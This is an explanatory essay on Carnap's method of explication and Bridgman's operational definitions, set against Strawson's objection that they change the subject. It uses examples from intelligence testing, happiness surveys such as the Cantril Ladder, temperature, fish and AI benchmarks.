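# Carnapian explication and the objection that operational definitions change the subject

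## What does it mean to define a concept by a test?

An operational definition gives a concept its meaning by naming the test or measuring procedure that decides when the concept applies. A school might define literacy as passing a certain exam, for example. Explication, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in 1950, is a broader method that replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this changes the subject, because someone who asks a question using a word in its old sense gets an answer that uses it in a new one. The same objection can also be raised against operational definitions.

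The complaint has become a practical one in AI research. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue it, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand multiple-choice questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. A benchmark's builders also name it, and some choose a word like "reasoning" or "understanding".

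Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark called "understanding". If the benchmark defines the word, the score alone establishes that the model understands. If the builders meant only to detect something that people already called understanding, whether the model understands depends on whether the benchmark detects it, which the score can't establish.

### Bridgman's length and Boring's intelligence

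The best-known statement of the idea came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter at very high pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that his experiments reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down. He had to set up one new measure after another, which gave him good reason to wonder what a concept means where nobody can measure it. Einstein's special theory of relativity pushed him toward the same question. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how an observer would judge this and found that the answer depends on the observer's motion.

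Bridgman (1927) wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. To measure a house lot, someone lays a rod with one end at the edge of the lot, marks where the other end falls, moves the rod forward in a straight line to the mark, and repeats. The length is the number of times the rod goes down. For Bridgman, the concept of length is just this procedure.

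Bridgman then asked what happens when the procedure no longer works. A person can board a slow street car and measure it with the rod as if it stood still, but nobody can board a cathode particle, an electron that crosses a vacuum tube at very high speed. For fast bodies Einstein used a different procedure. Observers with synchronised clocks stand at every point of the ground, and the two who are level with the ends of the moving body at a chosen instant note their positions. The body's length is the distance between those positions, measured with a rod in the ordinary way. The length measured on board stays the same at any speed, as far as experiments show, but Einstein's length changes with speed. Bridgman concluded that Einstein's "length" does not mean the same as the older one.

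The operations used to measure length also change at more familiar scales. A surveyor of a large estate measures one base line with a tape and calculates the other distances from angles between beams of light, assuming that light travels straight and that ordinary geometry holds. Astronomers have no such base line for remote stars, so they infer distance from such things as brightness and type of spectrum. Bridgman therefore wrote that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is "an entire different kind of thing" from saying a goal post is 100 metres away. Strictly, he thought, each set of operations should have its own name. He let physicists keep a single word so long as the procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever both are possible, but he regarded this as a convenience that might create too much ambiguity. By the same rule, two benchmarks called "understanding" that use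 different tasks would define two concepts.

Four years before Bridgman's book, the psychologist Edwin Boring treated the far more contested word "intelligence" the same way in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. Testers had observed that people's scores differ widely, that an adult's score barely changes when the adult repeats the test, and that those who do well on one test tend to do well on another. Boring argued that these facts show, in the first place, a capacity to do well in intelligence tests, and that measurable intelligence must at the start mean that capacity: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

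In Boring's essay, the sentence is closer to an apology than to the dogma it sounds like out of context. He called the definition narrow and offered it only as a point of departure until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also wished that they had picked a more technical word, since the ordinary sense of "intelligence" is much broader, but added that "the damage is done".

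After the First World War, US army psychologists reported that the average "mental age" of Americans was about fourteen, and the public was alarmed at being a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that the figure described only the capacity that the tests measure, which stops growing in adolescence, much as height does a few years later. He added that skill and knowledge keep accumulating, presumably throughout adult life, and that some competent army surgeons had scored low. Boring blamed the misunderstanding on the psychologists' vocabulary. They had reported a finding about test scores in words like "mental age" and "mental growth", and the public took it as a judgment of American minds.

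### The test as the meaning, and the test as a sign

Boring's essay treats intelligence in two ways. When he writes that intelligence is what the tests test, the test gives the word its whole meaning. A few paragraphs later he describes intelligence as a "common factor" in many abilities, as something like power in the physicist's sense, and as largely fixed by the age of five. These read as claims about something behind the scores, which the tests measure roughly and a better test might measure more precisely.

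Bridgman's early formula is an example of the strict use, in which the test is the whole meaning of the concept. A researcher who applies it to happiness holds that, for the purposes of the research, being happy means answering a certain questionnaire in a certain way. They may do so because they don't know what causes the answers and prefer to make no claim about it yet, not because they believe there is nothing inside people for the questionnaire to detect.

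Many psychologists who used Bridgman's terms seem to have meant something weaker. S. S. Stevens, a student of Boring's who promoted operational definitions in the 1930s, wrote that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately", meaning to respond differently to different stimuli. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger by the time since an animal's last feeding. Both are odd as statements of meaning. A rat that has gone six hours without food, for example, might not be hungry. But Tolman needed something he could control in an experiment, and he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads both men as "partially and temporarily specifying" how they used a word, by naming the observations they took as signs of the thing.

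Feest gave a later example, implicit memory, in an interview with Jon Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Implicit memory works without awareness, and psychologists first picked it out with priming tests, which look for the effect of an earlier exposure on a later response. Under some conditions people did poorly on ordinary tests of recall or recognition but well on priming tests, which led researchers to posit a separate kind of memory. They had a test before they had a well-developed concept. On Feest's account, the priming test was a tool for learning more about the object, and the findings could in time lead to different tests. That last step makes no sense on the strict use, where a different test would define a different object.

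Psychology courses tend to blur the distinction between measuring a symptom of a concept and defining the concept. In the usual story, as Green (1992) retells it in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a student who wants to study anger cannot measure it directly and so measures some supposed symptom, such as loudness of voice or blood pressure. These measures are then called the operational definitions of anger.

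### What a happiness questionnaire shows

The yearly World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to a single question, the Cantril Ladder. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and to say which step they stand on. The question does not contain the word "happiness", which the report's team considers an advantage because it makes the question easier to translate. In the 2026 ranking, Finland came first for the ninth year in a row, the Netherlands was in the top ten and Indonesia came 87th, according to The Star's *Finland tops world happiness rankings again as Thailand slips to 52nd* (2026).

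In *Global Attitudes to Happiness* (2026), the polling company Ipsos does use the word "happy". It asked 23,268 adults in 29 countries whether, taking all things together, they were very happy, rather happy, not very happy or not happy at all. Indonesia came first, with 85% happy, and the Netherlands second, with 84%. Some of the gap between the surveys' results may come from whom they reached and when, but the questions also differ a good deal.

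If a researcher defines happiness separately by each test, the two surveys do not conflict over whether Indonesians are about as happy as the Dutch or much less happy. The Dutch are far ahead in ladder-happiness, the two countries are level in Ipsos-happiness, and both statements are true. But the researcher cannot drop the prefix and say that the Dutch are happier, because neither survey supports a claim about happiness without a prefix.

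A researcher who takes each test as a sign of happiness has to explain the mismatch. One question may be a poor sign, or the ordinary word may cover several things that do not always occur together. The World Happiness Report favours the second explanation. It notes that people use "happiness" both for a positive emotional state and for a judgement on their life overall, and it uses the ladder partly because such judgements are more stable than reports of daily emotion. This researcher may say that the Dutch are happier only with evidence that the ladder tracks the kind of happiness the sentence is about.

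*The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to five wordings of the ladder question and asked them for words describing the top of the scale. With the original wording, 17.3% of the words concerned power or money. The share fell to about 11% without the ladder image, and to about 7% when the references to "bottom" and "top" were also removed. Scores on the original ladder also correlated more strongly with people's sense of their own social rank than did scores on a scale with happiness at its top. These results give a reason to suspect that the ladder measures some status along with happiness, but they don't discredit it, since most of the words were about other things and the sample was British.

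The suspicion that the test is faulty makes sense only if the score is a sign of happiness rather than happiness itself. If happiness is the ladder score, then Nilsson and colleagues discovered that happiness involves thoughts of rank, and they could not have discovered a fault in the test.

### What the definition buys and what it costs

Either way of using an operational definition helps observers to agree. Two psychologists who disagree about whether a rat is hungry can still agree on how many hours it has gone without food. Stevens wanted to define experience by reactions because science can measure reactions and record them publicly. The preprint *Re-assessing the role of operational definitions in psychology* lists objectivity, repeatability and fixed procedures among the assumptions behind such definitions. It proposes to relax these assumptions by treating a psychological trait as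 a hidden variable that a statistical model infers from several measures. This method is less simple but estimates the trait better, which will appeal only to people who think the trait exists.

The strict use also leaves no gap between score and concept. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure, and they can spend decades on the validity of a single test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Donald Gillies's point that if the measuring method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, by convention. Boring's essay applies the strict definition to critics who complained that intelligence tests reward speed and penalise people who work slowly but accurately. Boring answered that such people have less of what the tests measure, and that smooth working is some other ability,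 "not intelligence as the tests test it". Under his definition, the tests cannot leave out part of intelligence, as the critics claimed they had.

Critics of operationalism have also objected that it multiplies concepts without limit, excludes useful theoretical ones and never makes clear what counts as an operation. The problem of changing the subject arises even where none of those objections applies. When people ask whether someone is intelligent, or whether a country is happy, they use the word with its existing meaning, but the definer gives it another meaning and answers the question in that sense.

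The mathematician W. K. Clifford asked whether everything in the solar system might be changing size in the same proportion as it moves through space, so that nobody could detect the change. Measuring rods would change too, so no measurement with them could answer him, and Bridgman judged the question meaningless. He wrote that one could give it a meaning by imagining a being who watches from outside, but that this being would measure length by other operations, and the question would get its meaning "only by changing the significance of our terms". The same applies to an operational definition that comes after the question. If a new procedure makes a new concept, as Bridgman held, then a psychologist who gives a word its first procedure also gives it a new concept, and an old question that contains the word becomes a different question.

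Bridgman had a reply to the objection that operational definitions change the subject. He granted that no serious question is entirely without meaning, since the questioner had something in mind. But he thought that examining what they had in mind would often reveal a concept that rests on fictitious properties, such as Newton's absolute time, which flows evenly whatever happens in the world, and that it is then better to let the question go. This is persuasive for absolute time, because physicists had looked hard at every way of measuring time and found nothing that fits Newton's description. The ordinary concepts of happiness and understanding may be vague, and they may bundle several things together, but nobody has shown that they are empty. Until someone does, the asker can fairly say that the question is still open. Bridgman later conceded that his equation of meanings with operations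 was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context.

A benchmark builder who uses "understanding" strictly as the test defines it can truthfully report that the model with the 90% score understands. A teacher who wants to know whether the model would notice that a pupil's unusual proof is wrong would take this report as a yes, although the builder never tested that or claimed to. Boring's remedy was to keep the qualification attached, so that people speak of intelligence as the tests test it. This qualification keeps the teacher from being misled, but it doesn't answer her question. To answer it, a definer has to keep the new meaning close enough to the old one that the test result also tells her what she wanted to know. Carnap made that closeness an explicit requirement, alongside exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

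## What is explication, and how does it differ from defining by a test?

Carnap presents explication as groundwork for a theory of how evidence supports hypotheses in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), translated into Czech as *O explikaci*. Scientists often say that an experiment confirms a theory, and they understand one another well enough, but nobody had specified exactly when evidence confirms a theory or how strongly. Carnap calls the existing concept the explicandum and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum.

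Some explications define a concept by a test. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, gives the example of mineralogists, who follow Friedrich Mohs in explicating hardness by scratching. Roughly, one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other. Someone who defines strictly by a test only needs to fix a procedure. An explicator must also make clear which existing concept the new one replaces, and show that the new one stays close enough to it and serves the purpose better.

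### Pinning down the explicandum

Most scientific problems start from an exact question. Carnap's examples are the product of 3 and 5, and what happens when an electric current passes through water. An explication starts from an inexact concept, the explicandum, since an exact one would not need explication. Because nobody can state the explicandum exactly, Carnap argued that the explicator must do everything possible to make it clear in practice, or the discussion becomes pointless. His standard for this is modest. You know what I mean by a word, in a certain kind of context, if you can correctly predict how I would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers often skip this step and start answering questions such as what causality or justice is before checking that the question is clear enough to work on.

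Before explicating a word, people clarify which sense they mean, mostly by giving examples. Someone might explain that by "salt" they mean what cooks call salt, which leaves out most of the compounds that chemists call salts. They then explicate the word by proposing "sodium chloride" as the explicatum. With "true", they might set aside true friends and true democracies and keep the sense in which a statement or a report is true. The mathematician and philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert wanted a more thorough preparation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he proposed in 1771 that the analyst list a word's ambiguities and synonyms, map the neighbouring concepts, trace the history of the word's use and ask what purposes people use it for.

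Purpose matters a great deal with a word like "understands". The teacher with the unusual proof, for instance, might explain that she means what she would expect of a colleague who marks such work, not what people mean when they say that a phone understands their accent. This is not yet a definition, but a benchmark builder who hears it knows what an explicatum would have to do for her.

### Two concepts called "probability"

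This first step can also reveal that one word covers several concepts. Scholars of Carnap's day disagreed about what probability is, and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recounts that most of them attacked one another's definitions. Carnap instead looked at the explicandum behind each definition. He found degree of belief, credibility, relative frequency and several others, and sorted them into two groups, which he called probability₁, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and probability₂, the relative frequency of something in the long run.

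When a gambler says that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four, she is talking about many throws, so she means probability₂. When a biologist says that birds, given the fossils, probably descend from dinosaurs, there is no series of trials to count. The claim is about how strongly the fossils support the idea, which is probability₁. Carnap concluded that the two schools could drop their dispute, since each had explicated a different concept and science needs both.

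Bridgman might also have counted two concepts of probability, because people count outcomes in one case and weigh evidence in the other. Carnap distinguished the concepts by how people used the word before anyone defined it, so he could ask of any definition which existing concept it should replace. The World Happiness Report answers a similar question when it uses the Cantril ladder to measure people's judgement of their lives, not their moods.

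Carnap's word "confirms" also turned out to cover two concepts, which he had conflated in parts of the book's first edition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains the difference. Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H before evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) its probability given E.

- E *absolutely* confirms H if P(H | E) is above some threshold, say 0.9.
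- E *incrementally* confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a positive test raises a patient's probability of having it to 10%. The result confirms the diagnosis incrementally, because the probability has risen a hundredfold, but not absolutely, because the patient still probably doesn't have the disease.

Mixing the two concepts can lead to an absurd result, as the philosopher Carl Hempel noticed in 1945. One version uses two principles that sound reasonable. An observation confirms any hypothesis that entails it, and if an observation confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever the hypothesis entails. The hypothesis "the grass is wet and the moon is made of cheese" entails that the grass is wet, so wet grass confirms it. The hypothesis also entails that the moon is made of cheese, so wet grass confirms that too. By the same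 steps, any statement confirms any other.

The principle about entailed observations holds for incremental confirmation, and the principle about consequences holds for absolute confirmation. Wet grass slightly raises the tiny probability of the combined hypothesis, but that probability stays far below the threshold, and the probability that the moon is made of cheese does not change. Better measurements would not have helped, because the problem came from using one word for two concepts.

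### Fish and *piscis*

Once the explicandum is clear enough, the explicator proposes an explicatum and judges it by Carnap's four requirements. The first is similarity, which means that people can use the explicatum in most cases where they used the explicandum, although Carnap allowed considerable differences. The second is exactness, which means that explicit rules of use, such as a definition, tie the explicatum to a system of scientific concepts. The third is fruitfulness, which means that the explicatum helps state many general truths. These are empirical laws in most sciences and theorems in logic. The last is simplicity, which matters mainly when several candidates meet the other requirements about equally well.

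Carnap uses the concept of fish to show how these requirements can conflict. In its older use, "fish" meant roughly any animal that lives in water, so people who called whales and seals fish were making no mistake. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled "piscis". It covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, which excludes whales and seals. In Carnap's view, the zoologists had changed the rules for using a word because of discoveries about animals, but they had not refuted an old belief about whales.

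Carnap thought zoologists could have chosen a wider concept that kept the whales and seals, and that it could have been just as exact as piscis and much more similar to the old concept of fish. But the animals that fall under piscis have more in common than animals that merely live in water, so zoologists can make more true generalizations about them. Carnap counted a concept as more fruitful the more laws it helps to formulate, and in this case he accepted a large loss of similarity for the sake of fruitfulness.

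Piscis excludes whales but still counts as similar to the everyday concept of fish. Brun argues that Carnap cannot have meant similarity to be judged just by counting cases. The explicatum has to work in the contexts that matter for its purpose, and zoologists can say most of what they used to say about fish by talking about piscis, if sometimes in other words. Fishmongers can keep using the old concept. Similarly, Brun notes that the botanist's concept of a berry includes aubergines and bananas and excludes strawberries, which makes it useful in botany but not in recipes. On this reading, there is no general answer to how similar an explicatum has to be, and the explicator must say which departures are acceptable for each purpose.

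Brun also finds a tension in what Carnap says about exactness. Carnap insisted that the explicatum must be less vague than the explicandum, but piscis would have improved on "fish" even if it had been just as vague, because its advantage comes from which animals it includes. On vagueness, Brun therefore asks only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum. He also requires it to be unambiguous and free of contradictions, and he allows no trade-offs on either point.

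In a more recent explication, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet in 2006 as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto failed the last condition, and the other eight planets kept their status. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a simple and largely unproblematic explication. It helped that there were only nine accepted planets, so anyone could check the new definition against each one, whereas there is no such list for intelligence.

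### Warmer and temperature

Temperature is the example that comes closest to defining by a test, since a thermometer decides which of two things has the higher temperature. The explicandum is "warmer", as people judged it by the feeling on their skin. For Carnap, similarity here means that in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature must be higher. He described an exception in which someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer may show the same reading or even a slightly lower one. People then say that the room only seemed warmer, not that the thermometer was wrong, because they have adopted the scientific meaning of the word.

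A thermometer registers differences too small to feel, so Carnap did not require things that feel equally warm to have the same temperature. A temperature defined to stay the same whenever nobody feels a difference would match the old concept more closely, but it would be harder to measure and would make the laws more complicated. So the old concept guides the choice of the explicatum, and once there is a simple definition, people use it even in cases where they cannot tell by touch which thing is warmer.

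Scientists rely on the thermometer rather than on how warm things feel because temperature occurs in many important laws. In a sealed tank of gas, for example, pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, but no such law links pressure to how warm the tank feels. Carnap imagined that people could measure the expansion of mercury as exactly as they do now but had found no important law involving the result. In that case, he wrote, scientists would reject temperature as unfruitful and make do with the comparative concept "warmer".

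According to Carnap, something like this had happened in psychology. Psychologists sometimes defined a quantity by describing tests exactly, expected to find laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and gave the concept up. Under Bridgman's early formula, there is no reason to give it up, because the procedure still produces a number and so the concept keeps all its meaning. Carnap could grant that the concept has a meaning and still discard it because psychologists had found no such laws.

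### More or less satisfactory

Carnap held that we should ask whether an explicatum is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. He thought it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong, as we can with an answer to an arithmetic problem, because the explicandum is too inexact to settle the question.

The philosopher W. V. Quine, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, took the ordered pair in mathematics as typical of explication in general. The explicator finds out what a troublesome expression is useful for, then serves the same purposes with something less troublesome. In set theory, {3, 5} and {5, 3} are the same set, but mathematicians often need pairs in which the order counts, as it does in map coordinates. An ordered pair has to meet only one condition: if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x,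 y}}. On this definition (3, 5) is {{3}, {3, 5}} and (5, 3) is {{5}, {3, 5}}, which are different sets. The set {{y}, {x, y}} would have worked equally well, and it would be strange to ask which of the two an ordered pair really is.

Other explicata serve their purposes less completely. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Alan Turing's account of computability as the model case because it explicates the old idea of an effective procedure, a method that someone can carry out step by step without ingenuity. A *feasible* procedure, one that finishes in a reasonable time, is harder to explicate as convincingly. The usual proposal, the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, counts a procedure as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size n, such as n². But n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial, and for an input of size 10 it gives 10¹⁰⁰ steps,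 more than any computer will ever finish. How much this matters for a given purpose is debatable, but "feasible" was never exact enough for anyone to prove the thesis right.

Since there is no single correct explicatum, several can exist side by side for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an explicatum that satisfies everyone today may itself need explication later. The choice of explicatum is still not entirely a matter of taste. Zoologists chose the concept of piscis, but they did not decide how much the animals with gills have in common.

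### Intelligence as the score on test T

In the definition "intelligence is the score on test T", T could be an IQ test or a 100-metre run scored by time. Chen uses the run as an example of a definition that nobody would accept. The definition is exact, because it gives an explicit rule for applying the concept, any two observers with stopwatches will agree, and seconds and metres already belong to a well-developed system of measurement. It is also simple. It fails because fast runners are not in general the people whom anyone would call intelligent, and we can discover that only by looking beyond the definition at how people use the word.

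Defining intelligence by a score also does nothing to ensure fruitfulness, because the score may not be connected with anything else. IQ is fruitful, and Carnap listed it among the quantitative concepts, next to length and temperature. Scores on different tests correlate, as Boring's essay noted, and Chen reports that they also correlate strongly with school achievement. But psychologists learned this by testing large numbers of people. Had they found no such connections, "intelligence is what the tests test" would have been just as true and exact as it was for Boring, and IQ would have become one of the abandoned concepts that Carnap described.

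IQ has more trouble with similarity. Infants have no IQ score, and neither do people who cannot read the test or communicate with the tester, yet few would conclude that they have no intelligence. Critics also complain that the tests leave out creativity and emotional sensitivity. IQ is less simple than it looks, because it is a weighted combination of scores on several subtests, which the test makers then adjust to the scores of other people.

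The most interesting difficulty Chen raises is the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of between 5 and 25 points from one generation to the next. Test makers reset the average to 100 from time to time, so after a 25-point rise, the average person of the earlier generation would score only about 75 by the standards of the next. If intelligence is the score, the earlier generation was much less intelligent. Many researchers reject this conclusion and hold that scores rose faster than intelligence did.

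Someone who defines intelligence by the score could answer that people also once trusted their skin over the thermometer, and later learned not to. The comparison is fair, but we can explain why a room feels warmer to someone who comes in from the cold. Skin responds to changes in temperature as well as to temperature itself, and knowing this justifies overruling the feeling. According to Chen, those who use IQ scores as a definition do not yet have an adequate account of the Flynn effect. Until they do, it is not clear whether the scores should correct the ordinary judgement or the other way round.

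### How far lay people can vouch for a test

A psychologist can accept all of this and still define a concept by a test, if she holds the definition to Carnap's requirements. Suppose she has assembled a battery of puzzles, memory tasks and vocabulary questions, and does not know whether the scores reflect one ability, several, or practice at taking tests. She can say that, for now, she uses "intelligence" to mean the score. She then revises the battery as evidence comes in, and drops it if it proves unfruitful.

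Handled this way, operational definitions avoid two of the usual objections. They do not multiply without limit, because researchers stop using those that prove useless. They are also not arbitrary, because a psychologist who chooses her own questions does not control whether the answers correlate with anything. The remaining problem is similarity, which psychologists routinely check by asking experts and lay people whether a test's questions seem to concern the concept in its name. For example, researchers used focus groups to check the questions in the Affectometer 2, a questionnaire on mental health and well-being.

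This check takes little effort and is worth doing. It would eliminate the 100-metre race, and it would probably catch a happiness questionnaire that asks mainly about income. But it doesn't establish everything Carnap asked for, because his requirement is about the cases to which a concept applies. For temperature, that meant checking whether things that feel warmer have higher temperatures. For intelligence, it would mean finding pairs of people where others who know both well agree that one is more intelligent, then seeing which of the two scores higher. A focus group could approve every question and still be surprised by how the test ranks people.

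People who read a question may also fail to notice what it brings to mind for those who answer it. Nilsson and colleagues needed an experiment to find that the Cantril Ladder makes respondents think more about power and money, and a focus group probably would not have predicted this.

When lay people approve a test item, they have certain test-takers in mind. If someone multiplies two ten-digit numbers in her head, most of us would take it as a sign of unusual mental ability, and the task might well be accepted as an item on an intelligence test. But we don't take it as a sign of mental ability when a pocket calculator multiplies the same numbers.

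### Definitions for people and machines

Chen wants a definition under which "more intelligent" means the same thing whether one compares two people, two AI systems, or a person with an AI system. To judge the candidates, Chen uses Carnap's four requirements as the AI researcher Pei Wang adapted them in 2019 for working definitions of intelligence. The six candidates are IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting accurately.

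IQ scores are much less fruitful for machines than for people. Researchers have already built AI systems solely to solve IQ problems, and Wang warned that developers who aim at the score may train a system on each subtest separately instead of building one that can generalise. A system may also have seen the questions, or similar ones, in its training data, and so outscore a system that hasn't seen them but is better at other things. These problems threaten the connections that make IQ fruitful in people. A person who does well on the vocabulary section will probably do well at school because of facts about people, and those facts don't apply to a machine that takes the same test.

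One remedy would be an IQ test for AI systems, with harder questions and with scores that compare systems with one another. Chen points out that "IQ" would then have two meanings, one for people and one for machines, and that the definition would also become less exact.

Chen changes the third requirement. To estimate whether a definition will be fruitful, Chen asks whether researchers can test it at reasonable cost and whether the results reflect performance elsewhere. The second question is a sensible stand-in for Carnap's laws. If one system beats another on the test, then, other things being equal, it should also be likely to do so in similar situations outside the test, which is roughly what the teacher with the proofs wants to know. Ease of testing is a much weaker sign of fruitfulness, since Carnap saw psychological concepts abandoned even though they were easy to test.

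Some of the rival definitions also give different results in practice. Chen cites a review of many studies that found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ scores and tests of complex problem-solving. Squaring that gives about 0.18, so each score statistically accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The two definitions overlap, but ranking people by one will often produce a different order from ranking them by the other.

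Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This stays fairly close to the ordinary concept, since planning and learning both involve foresight, and it excludes a forecaster who can do nothing with her forecasts. Its weak point is exactness. Chen argues elsewhere that the words in a definition should mean the same thing for people and for AI systems, and that "memory" fails this standard because one can add more memory to a computer but not to a person. "Benefit" seems to fail for a similar reason. A trader who foresees a rise in prices benefits by buying early, but it is much harder to say what would count as a benefit to a language model that has correctly predicted the next word.

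Chen also hopes that the long debate about how intelligent AI systems are can now end, but Carnap's method supports this less than Chen supposes. An explicatum is satisfactory for a particular purpose, and people ask about intelligence for many purposes. A school that wants its proofs marked and a biologist comparing crows with apes could reasonably settle on different definitions, and neither would have to show that the other's was false.

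## What did Strawson object to?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson (1919–2006) thought the proper task of metaphysics was to describe the most basic concepts in our ordinary thinking, such as body, person and causation, and the connections between them. In 1963 he contributed an essay to *The Philosophy of Rudolf Carnap*, a volume edited by Paul Arthur Schilpp in which Carnap answered his critics. Strawson compared two ways of clarifying a concept. Carnap constructed an exact replacement, while Strawson described how people use the concept they already have.

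Strawson objected to giving people a scientific concept when they want to understand one that is used outside science. As Schroeder and Preston (2019) point out in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, he had no quarrel with explication when the aim was "getting an idea into shape for use in the formal or empirical sciences". He would have let zoologists have their concept of piscis, for example.

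Strawson thought it "utterly irrelevant" to offer formal explanations of scientific terms to someone who wants to understand the concepts of ordinary discourse. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. The book might teach him about valves, but he was wondering about people's feelings. Strawson added that laying down rules for exact and fruitful scientific concepts "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

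Strawson's reason was that the kinds of concept we use depend on what we use them for. Scientific uses of language are highly specialised, but people also use language to plead in court, to judge someone's character and to describe how things look and feel. *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "empty space". To a physicist it means a vacuum, but to a lay person it may mean a room with nothing in it or land without buildings or trees. The physicist's sense is more exact, but it wouldn't help a couple find somewhere to put a piano.

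### What Strawson counted as a philosophical problem

Strawson was mainly concerned with paradoxes, in which someone thinks about a set of concepts and feels driven to a conclusion that seems "paradoxical or unacceptably strange". Pinder (2018) gives a familiar example in *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy*. Some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience, so my present experience could belong to such a dream. It seems to follow that I don't know that I am not dreaming, and therefore that I don't know that I am sitting in my armchair. Each step looks reasonable, yet surely I do know that I am.

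For Strawson, a solution must show either where the argument goes wrong or why its conclusion is acceptable, and it must also explain why things seemed otherwise. Insisting that I know where I am sitting would not be enough, because I believed that before I met the argument, and that belief is part of what makes the argument puzzling.

Strawson also held that the people who feel such puzzles "know very well how to use the expressions concerned" (quoted in Österblom 2025, *Broadening Explication*). Someone who worries about dreams has no trouble saying whether a friend knows the way to the station. So "know" is already clear by Carnap's standard, which covered only simple, ordinary cases, yet the puzzle remains. Carnap replied that people often deceive themselves about how well they know the use of their words.

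Strawson recognised that philosophers do more than solve puzzles. They can also ask why it is natural for creatures like us to have the concepts we have, or examine a concept for its own sake. But the charge of changing the subject is clearest where there is a definite puzzle to solve.

### The plate that feels warm and cold

Strawson took one of his examples from the senses, where Carnap had explicated "warmer" by temperature. He asked whether, if the same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, it follows that the object is really neither. He thought that philosophers could answer such questions, but not by exercises in the scientific use of the concept of temperature. Pinder turns the question into an argument about a plate:

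- The plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke.
- Nothing can be both warm and cold.
- There is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong.
- So the plate is neither warm nor cold, and has no other property of that kind.

The conclusion is hard to accept. Two people can easily disagree about whether a bath is warm, so the same argument would show that bath water is never warm.

Now suppose we drop "warm" and "cold" and speak only of temperature. The plate feels to Jessica as if it has a high temperature and to Luke as if it has a low one, and it can't have both. To reach the old conclusion, we would have to add that there is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. Nobody would accept this, because we can put a thermometer on the plate. Temperature does not have to match what anyone feels, so either Jessica or Luke is mistaken, and the puzzle about warmth does not arise for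 temperature.

Defining temperature does not solve the puzzle about warmth. If the thermometer shows that Luke is wrong about the temperature, it doesn't follow that he is wrong to call the plate cold. People may use "cold" partly to describe an object and partly to express how it feels to them, and the thermometer reading is relevant only to the description. Even if we could prove that Luke is wrong about the cold as well, we would still have to explain why it seemed so reasonable to say that neither of them was wrong, and the definition of temperature doesn't explain that.

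A defender of Carnap might reply that science does explain it. Skin responds to changes in temperature, and Jessica may have come in from the snow while Luke has just had his hands in hot water. This helps a little, because it shows that neither has faulty skin, which is one reason to think neither is wrong. But it mainly explains why their sensations differ, which was already a premise of the argument. We still need to know whether someone who calls a plate warm is talking about the plate, the sensation or both, and that is a question about the everyday word "warm".

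A more promising solution, which Pinder credits to a referee, is that "warm" expresses two concepts. If it refers to a quality of the plate, there is reason to say that one person is wrong. If it refers to a sensation, the plate can be warm to Jessica and cold to Luke without contradiction. The argument fails either way, and it looks sound because we shift between the two senses. If this is right, it meets both of Strawson's demands without introducing a new concept. Carnap did much the same when he separated two concepts of probability before explicating either. So the clarification that Carnap wanted before an explication might sometimes solve the puzzle and make the replacement unnecessary.

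### When the old concept drops out

Pinder argues that Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies only when the explicator designs the new concept for science and also stops using the old one. On this reading, the charge is narrower than the view philosophers often attribute to Strawson, that explication is irrelevant to philosophy.

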